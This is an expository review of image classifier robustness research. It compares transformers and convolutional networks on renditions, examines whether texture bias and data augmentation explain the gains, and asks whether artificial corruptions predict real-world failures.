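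The transformer's ordinary accuracy was also 3.4 points lower, which may explain why it did no better on renditions. Still, the comparison shows that a network can rely much more on shape without recognizing more renditions. The transformer may have learned to use an object's outline in photographs but fail when an artist exaggerates or simplifies that outline.

### Unequal training

Paul and Chen compared four vision transformers with Big Transfer (BiT), a family of large ResNets, all trained on ImageNet-21K and then ImageNet. They report that the transformers did better on ImageNet-R than BiT networks with a similar number of parameters. This result adds little independent evidence to the study by Bhojanapalli and colleagues, because they took their ResNets from the makers of BiT and their transformers from the makers of ViT.

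Paul and Chen acknowledge that they did not compare transformers and BiT networks under identical training. The two used different optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network's parameters. Only the transformers trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network so that it does not rely too much on any of them. The study also did not examine sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that favors parameters that can change slightly without making the network much worse. Chen, Hsieh and Gong had used this method with transformers trained without large datasets.

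In one part of their study, Paul and Chen tested a small transformer, ViT-S/16, trained only on ImageNet rather than on the larger collections. It scored 26.1% on ImageNet-R, less than a point above ResNet-50. They present this network as confirmation that transformers do even better than convolutional networks with added attention. But on ImageNet-R it did worse than five of the seven convolutional networks with added attention in their comparison, including one with 13.7 million parameters, compared with the transformer's 22 million.

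In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) argued that such comparisons were unfair because some earlier studies had compared a ResNet-50 with a transformer more than three times its size, or had used different training images, augmentation and numbers of passes over the data. The team instead trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million parameters, for 100 passes over ImageNet, and the two networks had almost the same ordinary accuracy.

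The closest they came to a rendition set was Stylized-ImageNet, in which software repaints photographs to remove local textures but keep shapes. They also used ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C. For ImageNet-C, the table gives the mean corruption error, which is scaled so that AlexNet scores 100; lower is better. The other columns give accuracy in percent.

| Network and training | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C | Stylized-ImageNet |
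|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual ResNet training | 76.9 | 3.2 | 57.9 | 8.3 |
| ResNet-50, DeiT-S training | 76.3 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 8.2 |
| ResNet-50, best training found | 75.7 | 6.3 | 52.3 | 10.8 |
| DeiT-S | 76.8 | 12.2 | 48.0 | 13.0 |

In Bai and colleagues' tests, better training of ResNet-50 removed about a third of DeiT-S's lead on ImageNet-A and more than half of it on the other two sets. Training therefore has a larger role than suggested by their conclusion that it is not the main reason for the transformer's lead, which they base on DeiT-S still being ahead of the best ResNet-50. ImageNet-A is also a poor test for comparing the two models, because its makers chose images that ResNet-50 misclassified.

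A further experiment supports their conclusion. It used distillation, in which one network learns to imitate the outputs of another. A ResNet-50 that imitated DeiT-S scored only 5.2% on ImageNet-A, while a DeiT-S that imitated ResNet-50 scored 10.9%. Imitating the transformer's outputs did not give the ResNet the transformer's advantage on these images. Bai and colleagues attributed that advantage to the "self-attention-like architectures" of transformers. But a transformer differs from a ResNet in several other parts, and the experiment does not isolate the effect of self-attention.

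### Convolutional networks with parts from transformers

Two members of that team soon helped overturn the explanation. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) gave convolutional networks several features of transformers but no self-attention. They used ImageNet-R and the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, a dataset made by a different group. The networks in the main comparison trained for 300 passes through the training data with the procedure designed for DeiT, and they used similar amounts of computation per image.

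The team first tried four newer versions of the standard ResNet building block. These use depthwise filters, which need little computation because each processes a single channel. The table shows the version that did best on renditions, before and after the team added the features from transformers. Computation is in billions of operations per image, and accuracies are in percent.

| Network | Computation | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
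|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4.1 | 78.4 | 39.2 | 27.7 |
| DeiT-S | 4.6 | 79.8 | 41.9 | 29.1 |
| ResNet with newer blocks | 4.7 | 79.7 | 42.9 | 30.8 |
| The same with transformer features | 4.4 | 79.2 | 48.7 | 35.2 |

Newer blocks were enough to remove the transformer's lead on renditions. The four versions had ordinary accuracies of 79.6% to 80.0%, close to that of the DeiT-S transformer. They scored 41.3% to 42.9% on ImageNet-R and 29.1% to 30.8% on ImageNet-Sketch. Only one scored below DeiT-S on either set, by 0.6 points. Wang, Bai and colleagues describe these networks as still much less robust than DeiT-S, which is true on ImageNet-C and Stylized-ImageNet but not on renditions.

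The result is similar for larger networks. ResNet-200 and DeiT-B had almost the same ordinary accuracy (81.7% and 81.8%). ResNet-200 did slightly better on ImageNet-R (45.1% against 44.7%) and clearly better on ImageNet-Sketch (34.5% against 32.0%).

The team then made three changes to its own networks:

- The first layer divides the image into separate patches of 16 by 16 pixels, as a vision transformer does, instead of passing overlapping filters over it.
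- The depthwise filters cover a larger area, up to 11 by 11 positions instead of 3 by 3, so that each one combines information from more of the image.
- Each block keeps only one of its three activation layers, which apply a simple nonlinear function, and one of its three normalization layers, which keep the numbers in a suitable range.

Together, the changes raised the accuracy of the network in the table by 5.8 points on ImageNet-R and 4.4 on ImageNet-Sketch, while its ordinary accuracy fell by half a point. Any baseline that rises with ordinary accuracy, however it is fitted, would have predicted a small loss on renditions. At least in this case, then, changing the architecture improved accuracy on renditions beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts. The 2020 test by Taori and colleagues had not found such an improvement among the networks then available.

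In another of the four versions, patches alone raised accuracy on ImageNet-R from 41.3% to 44.8%, although ordinary accuracy fell from 79.7% to 78.5%. Patches of 4 by 4 pixels slightly lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R, and only larger ones raised it. This seems to contradict the results of Bhojanapalli and colleagues, whose transformers usually did better on renditions with patches of 16 pixels than with 32. But larger patches reduce a transformer's computation because it has fewer of them to process, and Wang, Bai and colleagues added layers to make up for this reduction.

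The study also repeated the distillation experiment with the four redesigned networks, using DeiT-S as the teacher. They scored between 45.9% and 49.3% on ImageNet-R, compared with 45.9% to 48.7% without a teacher. The networks were already better than the transformer and had little to gain from imitating it.

The reported improvement may be overstated, because Wang, Bai and colleagues tried several filter sizes and several positions for the remaining layers, and reported the choices that worked best on the same test sets. Some choices lowered ordinary accuracy by more than ten points. But all four versions improved by at least 3.5 points on ImageNet-R, and repeated training runs gave similar scores, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

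### How to compare architectures fairly

A fair test trains both architectures on the same images, including any used in pretraining. It also matches augmentation, network size and training length, since each can change the result.

Training two architectures identically is not always fair. When Bai and colleagues switched ResNet-50 to the optimizer used for DeiT-S, its ordinary accuracy fell by a point and it did worse on all three shifted sets. It is better to train each network with both procedures and tune each one with the same number of attempts. Researchers should choose among the attempts by their results on a separate set of ordinary photographs. If they choose by the score on ImageNet-R, the architecture with more attempts has an advantage.

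Models with similar numbers of parameters can require different amounts of computation. ViT-B/32 has about 88 million parameters and ViT-B/16 about 87 million, but Paul and Chen list 4.4 billion operations per image for ViT-B/32 and 17.6 billion for ViT-B/16. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that the two models differed by almost ten points on ImageNet-R after training on JFT-300M. A study should report both parameter count and computation, and try to match both.

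Longer training can matter as much as a change of architecture. When Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S for 300 passes instead of 100 and added the extra augmentation from its original training procedure, its accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 12.2% to 19.2%. ResNet-50 also improved, to 8.8%. Someone comparing a transformer trained for 300 passes with a ResNet trained for 100 would have attributed much of the improvement to the architecture.

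Models also have to be scored the same way to be compared. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-R ranges from 21.5% in the study by Bhojanapalli and colleagues to 39.2% in the study by Wang, Bai and colleagues. This gap of almost 18 points is far larger than any difference between architectures in the matched comparisons, so a transformer's score from one paper cannot be compared with a ResNet's score from another.

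Finally, each architecture needs several sizes and several training runs. If researchers compare one network of each type, the one that is more accurate on photographs will often be more accurate on renditions too, and they can't tell whether its architecture gave any further benefit. With several sizes, they can plot a curve for each architecture and compare the two at the same accuracy on photographs or the same amount of compute.

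## Testing whether data augmentation helps

Data augmentation changes a network's training images but not its architecture. The main reason to expect it to help on renditions is the hypothesis that convolutional networks are biased toward texture. A plush leopard has roughly the right shape but the wrong texture, so a network that depends on fur should fail on it. If some of the leopards in the training images also have the wrong texture, the network should be more likely to learn their shape as well.

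### The cue-conflict experiment

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known test of the hypothesis. Some earlier results did not fit many researchers' assumption that networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. For example, a network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels still reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet.

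The team first tried removing texture. Networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes of objects, and worse still on outlines. But a network that has only seen photographs may fail on an outline simply because it is unfamiliar, whatever cue the network normally uses. The team therefore built images that still looked fairly natural but in which shape and texture pointed to different answers:

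1. They collected 160 photographs of objects on a white background and 48 pictures of textures, in 16 broad categories such as cat, bottle and truck. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the test classified correctly.
2. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one image in the style of another, to give the objects other textures. One result was a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 images in this way.
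3. They showed the images briefly to ten people, who clicked on the category they saw, and gave the same images to the networks.

The shape bias of a person or network is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

Shape bias excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. There were many of these because some images were hard to recognize. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, 17.2% for VGG-16, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet.

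### Training on repainted photographs

Geirhos and colleagues then asked whether the architecture or the training images caused the bias. They repainted every ImageNet training photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434, and called the result Stylized-ImageNet. They used a fast form of style transfer that works on a network's internal description of an image. Each channel of that description, *X*, has a mean μ and a spread σ across the image. The method replaces them with the painting's values, μ<sub>s</sub> and σ<sub>s</sub>:

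$$\hat{X} = \sigma_s\,\frac{X - \mu}{\sigma} + \mu_s$$

A second network turns the adjusted description back into a picture. The picture mostly keeps the photograph's layout, but its colors and textures resemble the painting's.

A ResNet-50 trained on these repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%, so the architecture can learn shapes. Networks apparently rely less on shape when trained on ordinary photographs because texture is enough to classify many of them. Texture was not enough for the repainted pictures, on which the network restricted to 9-pixel patches reached a top-5 accuracy of only 10.0%, even after training on them.

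Training on repainted pictures alone lowered top-1 accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both kinds of picture gave 74.6% and reduced the error on ImageNet-C's artificial corruptions. Geirhos and colleagues attributed this improvement to greater use of shape.

### The other augmentation methods

Hendrycks and colleagues compared style transfer with simpler and more elaborate methods. Their style-transfer network has the same error on ordinary images and corruption score as the one Geirhos and colleagues trained on both kinds of picture, so it is probably the same network.

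Speckle noise, the simplest method, multiplies each pixel value by 1 + *z*, where *z* is a random number from a normal distribution. This makes bright areas grainier than dark ones, but surfaces otherwise look much the same.

AugMix applies random sequences of simple operations to a photograph and blends the results. The operations include shifting the image sideways, reducing the number of brightness levels and inverting the brightest pixels.

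DeepAugment was new. It uses an image-to-image network, a neural network whose output is another picture. One of the two that the team used, EDSR, enlarges small images and fills in detail. The other, CAE, compresses an image and reconstructs it. The team deliberately disrupted both:

1. Load the network with the weights from its original training.
2. Distort the weights with a random selection of operations, such as reversing their signs, setting them to zero or transposing the filters.
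3. Pass a photograph through the network. Along the way, apply another random selection of operations to the activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Examples are flipping them or reversing the sign of some of them.
4. Save the distorted picture with the photograph's original label.
5. Go on to the next photograph. The published outline of the program draws new weight distortions with a probability of 5% before each photograph, so about 20 in a row share the same distorted weights, but it draws new activation distortions every time.
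6. Repeat the process with the other network, then train the classifier on the original photographs and both distorted copies.

The outputs have strange colors, smears and patterns, but people can usually still recognize the object. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they chose the networks arbitrarily and did not tune the operations.

DeepAugment has to produce its copies before training starts. Passing a whole batch of photographs through the disrupted network at once would distort them all in the same way, and handling them one at a time during training would be slow. A variant called Noise2Net avoids this problem and does not need a trained image-to-image network at all. It passes each photograph through four blocks with random weights, each of which computes

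$$\text{Block}(x) = x + \varepsilon\, f(x)$$

Here *f* is a small untrained convolutional network, and ε is a random strength between 0.375 and 0.75. The photograph stays recognizable because each block adds its distortion to its input instead of replacing it. Noise2Net draws new weights for every batch and new filter sizes for every pass over the data. It also gives each photograph in a batch its own filters, so no two get the same distortion.

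### Results on ImageNet-R

The table gives error rates and gaps in percentage points for a ResNet-50 with each kind of training. The last column is effective robustness, ρ, based on the same illustrative line through ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 as before.

| Training | Error on photographs | Error on renditions | Gap | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 63.9 | 56.0 | 0 |
| Speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 | 54.0 | 2.7 |
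| Style transfer | 8.9 | 58.5 | 49.6 | 9.4 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 51.8 | 1.3 |
| DeepAugment with EDSR only | 7.9 | 60.3 | 52.4 | 3.6 |
| DeepAugment with CAE only | 7.6 | 58.5 | 50.9 | 4.1 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 50.3 | 4.3 |
| Noise2Net | 7.2 | 57.6 | 50.4 | 3.1 |
| DeepAugment and Noise2Net | 7.4 | 56.0 | 48.6 | 5.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | 45.2 | 11.1 |

The paper prints a gap of 55.1 for EDSR alone, which does not match its own error rates and must be a misprint.

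Every method lowered the error on renditions. With 30,000 images, chance in which renditions were chosen can change the difference between two methods' error rates by about 0.8 points either way. Given that margin, the more diverse methods (style transfer, AugMix, DeepAugment and Noise2Net) are close to one another, but all four clearly lowered the error much more than speckle noise did.

AugMix and style transfer have about the same error on renditions, but most of AugMix's gain came with better accuracy on photographs. An ordinary ResNet-101 has the same 7.1% error on photographs as AugMix, and its 60.7% error on renditions is only 1.8 points higher. Style transfer made the network worse on photographs but still reduced its error on renditions by 5.4 points.

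DeepAugment alone lowered the error by 6.1 points and AugMix alone by 5.0. Together they lowered it by 10.7, almost the sum of the two, which suggests that they help with largely different weaknesses. Adding Noise2Net to DeepAugment lowered the error by only another 1.8 points, presumably because both distort images in similar ways.

DeepAugment with AugMix helped a bigger network almost as much. It lowered the error of ResNeXt-101 32×8d from 57.5% to 47.9% and its gap from 51.3 to 41.8 points, so network size and augmentation helped largely independently of each other.

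Style transfer makes training photographs look like paintings, so it may help on ImageNet-R just because the test also contains paintings. This cannot explain the result for Noise2Net, which uses no paintings or other outside pictures and had an even lower error on renditions.

Longer training is harder to rule out as an explanation, because DeepAugment triples the number of training pictures and Hendrycks and colleagues do not say whether they adjusted the number of passes through the data. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* compares 48 ResNet-50s, including two trained with PixMix, a related method that blends photographs with pictures such as fractals. Doubling PixMix training from 90 to 180 passes raised accuracy on renditions by only 0.4 percentage points, to 40.3%. If the same holds for DeepAugment, training length accounts for little of its gain.

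That comparison dates from April 2024 and includes only networks trained without outside photographs. DeepAugment with AugMix, by then four years old, still had the highest accuracy on ImageNet-R, at 46.8%, ahead of 45.8% for NoisyMix, which blends training images and adds noise. It also had the highest accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, at 32.6%, compared with 24.1% for ordinary training.

### Why adversarial training did badly

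Hendrycks and colleagues also counted adversarial training as a form of augmentation, and it was the only form that raised the error on renditions. The network they used was trained with a fast method that could change each pixel by up to 4 steps on a scale of 255, and it had an unusually high error of 46.2% on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

In the comparison of 48 networks, one of the others with adversarial training of the same strength had a lower error on ordinary photographs, 36.1%. It classified 38.9% of the renditions correctly, compared with 36.2% for ordinary training. Accuracy on renditions was 41.0% with changes of only 1 step, about the same as with AugMix, and 34.8% with changes of 8 steps. So adversarial training can help on renditions if it is mild enough, though it somewhat lowers accuracy on photographs.

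### ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet

DeepAugment's success did not extend to ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, where Taori and colleagues found no effective robustness from it.

The later comparison gives similar results for ImageNetV2. DeepAugment with AugMix raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 63.1% to 63.7%, a difference that could be due to chance with 10,000 images. DeepAugment alone raised it by 2.1 points, to 65.2%, but raised accuracy on the original validation photographs by only 0.5 points. However, the unmodified ResNet-50 is slightly below the line for standard models on ImageNetV2, so this gain would probably put DeepAugment less than a point above that line.

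This pattern fits the texture-bias hypothesis. Both sets consist of photographs of real objects, so making a network less dependent on texture should help little, just as most augmentation did not help with French storefronts. However, the same pattern would appear if augmentation prepared networks for unusual colors, contrasts and edges in general, without changing how much they rely on shape.

### Whether shape bias rose with accuracy

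Hendrycks and colleagues concluded from their results that diverse augmentation reduces texture bias, but they did not measure the texture bias of any network. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* measured it in 48 networks, using the cue-conflict images. The networks all have the same architecture, so differences in architecture cannot explain the results. The table shows nine of them, with accuracies in percent.

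| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer recipe from Torchvision | 0.17 | 80.3 | 41.6 |
| Ordinary | 0.21 | 76.2 | 36.2 |
| AugMix | 0.30 | 77.5 | 41.0 |
| NoisyMix | 0.32 | 77.1 | 45.8 |
| DeepAugment | 0.39 | 76.7 | 42.3 |
| Very noisy photographs | 0.51 | 67.2 | 36.6 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 0.52 | 75.8 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial, up to 8 steps | 0.72 | 54.5 | 34.8 |
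| Repainted photographs only | 0.81 | 60.2 | 40.2 |

The results for Hendrycks and colleagues' own methods fit their explanation well. Shape bias and accuracy on renditions rise together from ordinary training to AugMix, then DeepAugment, then the two combined.

Other networks do not fit the pattern that more shape bias goes with higher accuracy on renditions. The newer training recipe from Torchvision, a software library for image models, produced a network with even more texture bias than the ordinary ResNet-50, yet it classified 5.4 points more renditions correctly. NoisyMix had a much lower shape bias than the best network on renditions but came within a point of its accuracy. Training on very noisy photographs gave about the same shape bias as DeepAugment with AugMix but almost no gain on renditions.

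Some of these exceptions have to do with general accuracy. The Torchvision network is much better on photographs, and the network trained on noisy photographs is much worse, which affects their scores on renditions. The network trained only on repainted photographs scored 16 points lower than the ordinary network on ImageNet but four points higher on renditions. This is hard to explain unless its greater use of shape, or its lesser use of texture, helped considerably.

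Across all the networks without adversarial training, shape bias correlated moderately with average accuracy on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and repainted photographs. Among those with adversarial training, accuracy was highest at a shape bias of about 0.5 and fell beyond that. The study concludes that shape bias may help with renditions and sketches but cannot explain robustness in general. Networks with higher shape bias also tended to be less accurate on ordinary photographs.

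Three of the 48 networks come close to a controlled experiment. Yingwei Li and colleagues had trained them on images that combine the shape of one training photograph with the texture of another. The network trained to name the object that supplied the shape scored 40.6% on ImageNet-R, the one trained to name the object that supplied the texture scored 36.8%, and the one trained to name both scored 40.8%. Ordinary training scored 36.2%. All three networks had seen similarly strange images, but only the two that had to identify shapes improved much. The texture network was also about a percentage point less accurate than the shape network on ordinary photographs, but that can explain only part of the 3.8-point gap between them on ImageNet-R.

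The same study offers another possible explanation for DeepAugment's success. It tested each network on images with only coarse structure and on images with only fine detail. DeepAugment with AugMix kept an average of 84% of its normal accuracy on the first set and 9% on the second, compared with 63% and 1% for the ordinary ResNet-50. Fine detail includes much of what people call texture, so a network that had simply given up texture for shape should not have improved on both. Augmentation may instead have taught the network to use a wider range of cues, so that it can still recognize an object when some are missing.

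### More shape bias, less robustness

In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the effect of shape from that of varied styles. Repainting a photograph makes its texture useless for classification, but it also exposes the network to more varied pictures. Either the loss of useful texture or the added variety could produce the robustness that Geirhos and colleagues had credited to shape.

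The team therefore looked for training pictures that encourage networks to use shape, without adding varied styles. They used software to reduce photographs to edge maps, which are white outlines on a black background. They also repainted some edge maps in the style of paintings, and blended other repainted maps with the original photographs. The networks were ResNet-18s, and most trained first on one of these sets and then on the same set combined with ordinary photographs. The team used only 20 ImageNet classes to save computation. All the networks classified about 87% of ordinary photographs correctly.

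The table shows how many shape and texture answers each network gave on 100 cue-conflict images, and its average accuracy on ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions. Shape bias is calculated from the two counts with the formula that Geirhos and colleagues used.

| First training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7 |
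| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0 |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6 |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0 |

Training on edge maps greatly increased shape answers but slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted photographs. Training on the blended pictures gave the highest accuracy, with relatively few shape answers. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that varied styles cause the robustness to corruption and that the greater use of shape is a byproduct. They found the same pattern with 200 classes and with three other architectures, including ResNet-50.

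Mummadi and colleagues' ranking of the networks by shape bias depends on the measure. They count shape answers, so the network trained on edge maps appears more shape-biased than the one trained on repainted photographs. The original formula reverses this order, because the network trained on repainted photographs almost never chose the texture. The main conclusion holds either way, since the edge-map network has a far higher shape bias than the ordinary one by both measures and is no more robust to corruption.

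The experiment is less informative about renditions. Noise and blur damage outlines as well as textures, so relying more on shape doesn't necessarily help with them. Cartoons and plush toys usually have clear outlines, so shape should be more useful for recognizing them. Mummadi and colleagues did not test renditions, but they tested their networks on edge maps, which somewhat resemble the images in ImageNet-Sketch, made from photographs outside the training set. A network trained only on photographs recognized 18.5% of the edge maps, and one trained on repainted photographs recognized 48.6%, although it had never seen an edge map. Training on repainted photographs clearly helped the network recognize outlines, either because it relied more on shape or because its training images were more varied.

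They also took a network trained on ordinary photographs, kept its filters fixed, and used repainted photographs to retrain only the scale and offset that its normalization layers apply to each channel. Its shape answers rose from 63 to 130 out of 400. The network had apparently learned shape features from ordinary photographs, but they had little influence on its answers. Augmentation may therefore work partly by changing how much existing features count, and only partly by teaching new ones.

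### Doubts about the bias itself

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, question whether the cue-conflict experiment measured texture bias in the first place. They raise three objections to its design:

- The "textures" also contained colors and small shapes. In one image, for example, a boat has the texture of chairs, and parts of the chairs are visible.
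- Style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, so the image contained much more evidence for the texture category than for the shape category.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each category, which may have prompted them to look for matching outlines.

They also argue that the experiment measured preference between two contradictory cues, not dependence on either one. To measure dependence, they weakened one cue at a time and recorded how much accuracy was left. They smoothed surfaces to weaken texture, removed color, or cut the image into a grid and shuffled the squares. Shuffling a 3 by 3 grid destroys the overall shape but leaves many parts intact, while a 6 by 6 grid breaks up the parts too. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs in 16 categories, and people now chose from written names instead of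 icons.

The table gives the share of normal accuracy that remained.

| | Texture weakened | Overall shape destroyed | Small shapes destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | – | – | 62% |
| People | – | – | 76% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that ResNet-50 depends mainly on small shapes, such as parts of an object, rather than on texture. Modern training, with stronger augmentation and longer schedules, removed much of this dependence without changing the architecture.

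The evidence does not fully support the conclusion, because the smoothing filter left about half of the texture in place when the team measured it at nearly the same settings. A network that keeps 80% of its accuracy under these conditions might keep much less with no texture. Most of the photographs were also ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence, so they may contain more redundant evidence of their class than usual.

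The disagreement is partly about how to define texture and shape. Geirhos and colleagues count a wall of bottles as a bottle texture, while Burgert and colleagues would say that each bottle still has a shape. Both find that a basic ResNet-50 relies too little on the whole object and too much on small areas of the image.

The difference between preference and dependence matters more for renditions. A line drawing has hardly any texture, so it tests how well a network classifies images without texture, as in the experiment by Burgert and colleagues. A plush toy has a texture that may suggest a cushion or a blanket, so it tests which cue the network follows when shape and texture conflict, as in the cue-conflict experiment. A network could therefore improve on the drawings and the toys in ImageNet-R for different reasons.

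Small shapes may also explain why the newer Torchvision recipe helped on renditions without raising shape bias. Artists change an object's details as well as its surface, for example by drawing an eye as a dot. If modern training makes a network less dependent on any one detail, the network should do better on such pictures even if it still classifies by texture rather than outline when the two conflict. To test this, researchers could shuffle squares of ordinary photographs, measure how much accuracy each of the 48 networks keeps, and see whether that predicts accuracy on each type of rendition better than shape bias does.

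## Whether artificial image corruptions predict real-world failures

Software can blur or darken an existing test set much faster than people can collect and label real pictures. ImageNet-C, which is made this way, would therefore be very useful if models that do well on it also did well on unaltered pictures. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic shifts is at most weakly related to robustness to natural ones. Hendrycks and colleagues replied with results on ImageNet-R and a small set of real blurry photographs, and called ImageNet-C a "controlled and systematic proxy for real-world robustness".

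### The correlations among 204 models

Taori and colleagues calculated each model's effective robustness, its accuracy beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts, on both synthetic and natural shifts. They used the Pearson correlation, *r*, to measure how closely the two values are related across models. It is 1 if the models lie exactly on a rising line, 0 if there is no linear relation and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line. They left out the standard models, which define the baseline.

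One synthetic measure is average accuracy under 20 kinds of corruption, most of them in two versions. The other is average accuracy under adversarial attacks, the misleading pixel changes used in adversarial training. The correlation (*r*) with robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for attacks. Robustness to corruption therefore accounts for only about 6% (0.24²) of the variation in robustness on that dataset.

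The table gives the correlations for all the natural shifts. The last row comes from a separate analysis, and the other rows come from the paper's full list, which has slightly different values for ImageNetV2.

| Natural shift | Corruptions | Adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.60 | 0.30 |
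| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, neighboring frames | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| YTBB-Robust, neighboring frames | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The correlations with corruptions are much higher for video frames than for ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, so "weakly related" fairly describes only some of these shifts. The correlation for ImageNetV2 is low partly because the models differ too little in effective robustness for any synthetic test to predict the differences well. Their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 ranges only from about −1.4 to 2.1 points, and part of that is the usual scatter between networks.

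Some individual corruptions predict better than the average of all of them. Brightness had the highest correlation with ImageNetV2, at 0.56, but only in the published ImageNet-C files, which are compressed as JPEGs. When Taori and colleagues brightened the pictures in memory without saving them, the correlation fell to 0.34, and on ObjectNet it fell from 0.48 to 0.11. The file format affected the result about as much as the choice of corruption did.

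A few correlations are strongly negative. For example, models with more effective robustness to low contrast tended to have less effective robustness on neighboring frames in ImageNet-Vid-Robust (*r* = −0.61). Adversarially trained networks probably explain much of this correlation, because they have high effective robustness on neighboring frames but perform poorly on low-contrast images.

### Training on a corruption

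Even a high correlation does not mean that training on a corruption will help with the natural shift. Taori and colleagues give the example of a network trained on pictures with altered color saturation. Its accuracy fell by 1 point when they altered the saturation of the test pictures, while an ordinary network's fell by 12. On neighboring video frames, the saturation-trained network's accuracy fell by 18 points and the ordinary network's by 19.

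Taori and colleagues use the same example to criticize an earlier study by Gu and colleagues, which reported correlations near 0.95 between robustness on video and robustness to color changes. That study did not fully adjust for ordinary accuracy. A generally better model does better on both tests, which produces a high correlation even if the two kinds of robustness are unrelated. Taori and colleagues also used more carefully checked video frames, so the adjustment may not be the only reason their correlations were lower.

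However, their own results include cases in which training on corruptions helped. A ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed pictures was 6.3 points more accurate on single frames from YTBB-Robust than the same network without this training, and its effective robustness there was 5.4 points. Another ResNet-50, trained on a mixture of noise, low contrast, motion blur and JPEG compression, gained 5.0 points of accuracy on those frames. Its effective robustness was 4.8 points there but 0.05 on ImageNetV2.

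### Real Blurry Images

Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether artificial corruptions predict real-world failures for one type of corruption, blur. They searched Flickr for ImageNet class names plus the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 photographs from 100 classes, a set they called Real Blurry Images. They compared it with the four blurs in ImageNet-C, which imitate an out-of-focus lens, frosted glass, a moving camera and a rapid zoom.

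The table gives error rates in percent. The first column is for ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the second is the average over the four artificial blurs.

| Model | Ordinary photographs | Artificial blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 65 | 58.7 |
| With ImageNet-21K pretraining | 22.4 | 59 | 54.8 |
| With CBAM | 22.4 | 62 | 56.5 |
| With adversarial training | 46.2 | 74 | 71.6 |
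| With speckle noise | 24.2 | 62 | 56.9 |
| With style transfer | 25.4 | 61 | 56.7 |
| With AugMix | 22.5 | 54 | 54.4 |
| With DeepAugment | 23.3 | 55 | 54.2 |
| With DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2 | 45 | 51.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 21.7 | 58 | 54.3 |

In the original table, the ResNet-152 row mixes normalized scores with a plain error rate. Its values for the four artificial blurs are 67, 81, 66 and 74, which average 72, but the row gives an average of 58. The same four values appear in another table in the paper as normalized scores, meaning the model's error divided by AlexNet's. The 58 and the other rows are plain error rates. ResNet-50 appears in both tables, so its numbers can be used to convert the four scores to error rates of about 55, 66, 52 and 59, which do average 58. A reader who took the printed scores for error rates would conclude that the larger ResNet-152 makes more errors than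 ResNet-50 on artificially blurred images, when it makes fewer.

### How well artificial blur predicted real blur

Hendrycks and colleagues note that the two kinds of blur rank the models similarly, but they don't calculate a rank correlation. To do so, one ranks the models on each test, takes the difference *d* between each model's two ranks, and computes

$$r_s = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6 \times 9.5}{10 \times 99} \approx 0.94$$

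where *n* is the number of models and the two models tied at 62% share a rank. Leaving out the adversarially trained network, which is last on both tests, gives 0.92.

Differences in general model quality do not fully explain this result. Ranking the same ten models by their error on ordinary photographs gives a correlation of only 0.47 with their error on real blur. The clearest case is DeepAugment with AugMix, which made ResNet-50 slightly worse on ordinary photographs but lowered its error on real blur by 7 points. This gain is strong evidence against the claim that synthetic interventions never help on natural shifts.

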